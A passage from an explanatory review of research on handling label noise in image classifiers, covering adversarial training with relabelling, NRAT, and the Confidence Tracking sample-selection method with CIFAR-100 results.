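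The loss threshold matches the 20% noise rate, which is usually unknown in practice. In a dataset with 2% wrong labels, a batch would contain two or three errors on average, and the rest of the highest-loss fifth would be correctly labelled.

Zhu and colleagues tested the relabelling network on CIFAR-10 test images, perturbing a varying share of them. A network with standard training on clean labels did best on unperturbed images, but its accuracy dropped sharply once more than about 20% were perturbed, and its labels were useless when all were. With at least 60% of the images perturbed, the adversarially trained networks labelled roughly 50% to 66% of them correctly. The relabelling network did better than a PGD-AT network trained on the same noisy data without relabelling, so relabelling helped on balance under uniform noise, where most disagreements are real errors. Zhu and colleagues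 did not report how many correct labels the algorithm overwrote.

### Later work on selecting examples

Later results confirm that adversarial training alone is not enough to deal with label noise. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nrat*, found that it typically performs worse as the noise rate rises, which agrees with the lower CIFAR-10 test accuracies that Zhu and colleagues saw at higher noise rates. The NRAT algorithm adds techniques from noisy-label research to adversarial training. It matched or beat leading adversarial training methods on both the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy and robust overfitting.

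*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), concludes that current approaches still treat atypical examples and label noise as the same thing, although a network should memorise atypical examples and not wrong labels. One criterion the survey describes is that valid rare examples, unlike outliers, lose little accuracy under attack. The CIFAR-100 results of Xu and colleagues cast doubt on this, since accuracy on atypical test images fell from about 40% to 10% under attack.

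A more promising approach looks at how predictions change during training. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that, early in training, the probability of the true class usually rises faster than that of any other class, even for images that the network finds hard. A difficult but correctly labelled photograph of a dog may have a "dog" probability of only 0.3 after 30 epochs, and so a loss of 1.2, as high as that of many mislabelled images. But its "dog" probability will usually have risen faster than that of any other class. For a cat mislabelled "dog", the "cat" probability will usually have risen faster than the "dog" probability.

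After each epoch, Confidence Tracking records the difference between the probability of an image's given label and that of every other class. It applies the Mann–Kendall test, which compares all pairs of epochs and counts how often the later value is higher. Thirty epochs give 435 pairs, and the difference must rise in about 65% of them to pass at the 1% significance level Pan and colleagues use. The method accepts a label only if the differences to all the other classes pass. It adds the images with accepted labels to those that an existing selection method has already accepted.

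The next table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100 with two existing methods. GMM divides the images into two groups by their loss, and DIST sets a separate threshold for each image based on the network's past confidence.

| Label noise | GMM | GMM with tracking | DIST | DIST with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% symmetric | 63.95% | 65.17% | 65.59% | 65.51% |
| 40% between similar classes | 65.29% | 68.84% | 66.74% | 69.05% |
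| about 40% human errors | 60.22% | 62.73% | 60.97% | 62.18% |

Across four kinds of noise on CIFAR-100, tracking raised the average share of correct labels that GMM accepted from 69.3% to 82.4%. The share of accepted labels that were correct changed little. Tracking helped most when the wrong labels came from similar classes, where the loss is least informative.

Pan and colleagues used standard training, so it remains to be tested whether the same trends appear under adversarial training, where networks fit hard examples more slowly. The method also depends on other images to raise the probability of the correct label. If a plate looks like an apple, the network's prediction may move towards "apple" first, and the test would then reject the plate's correct label. An image that resembles nothing else in the training set may show no clear trend, as we would expect from Feldman's argument.
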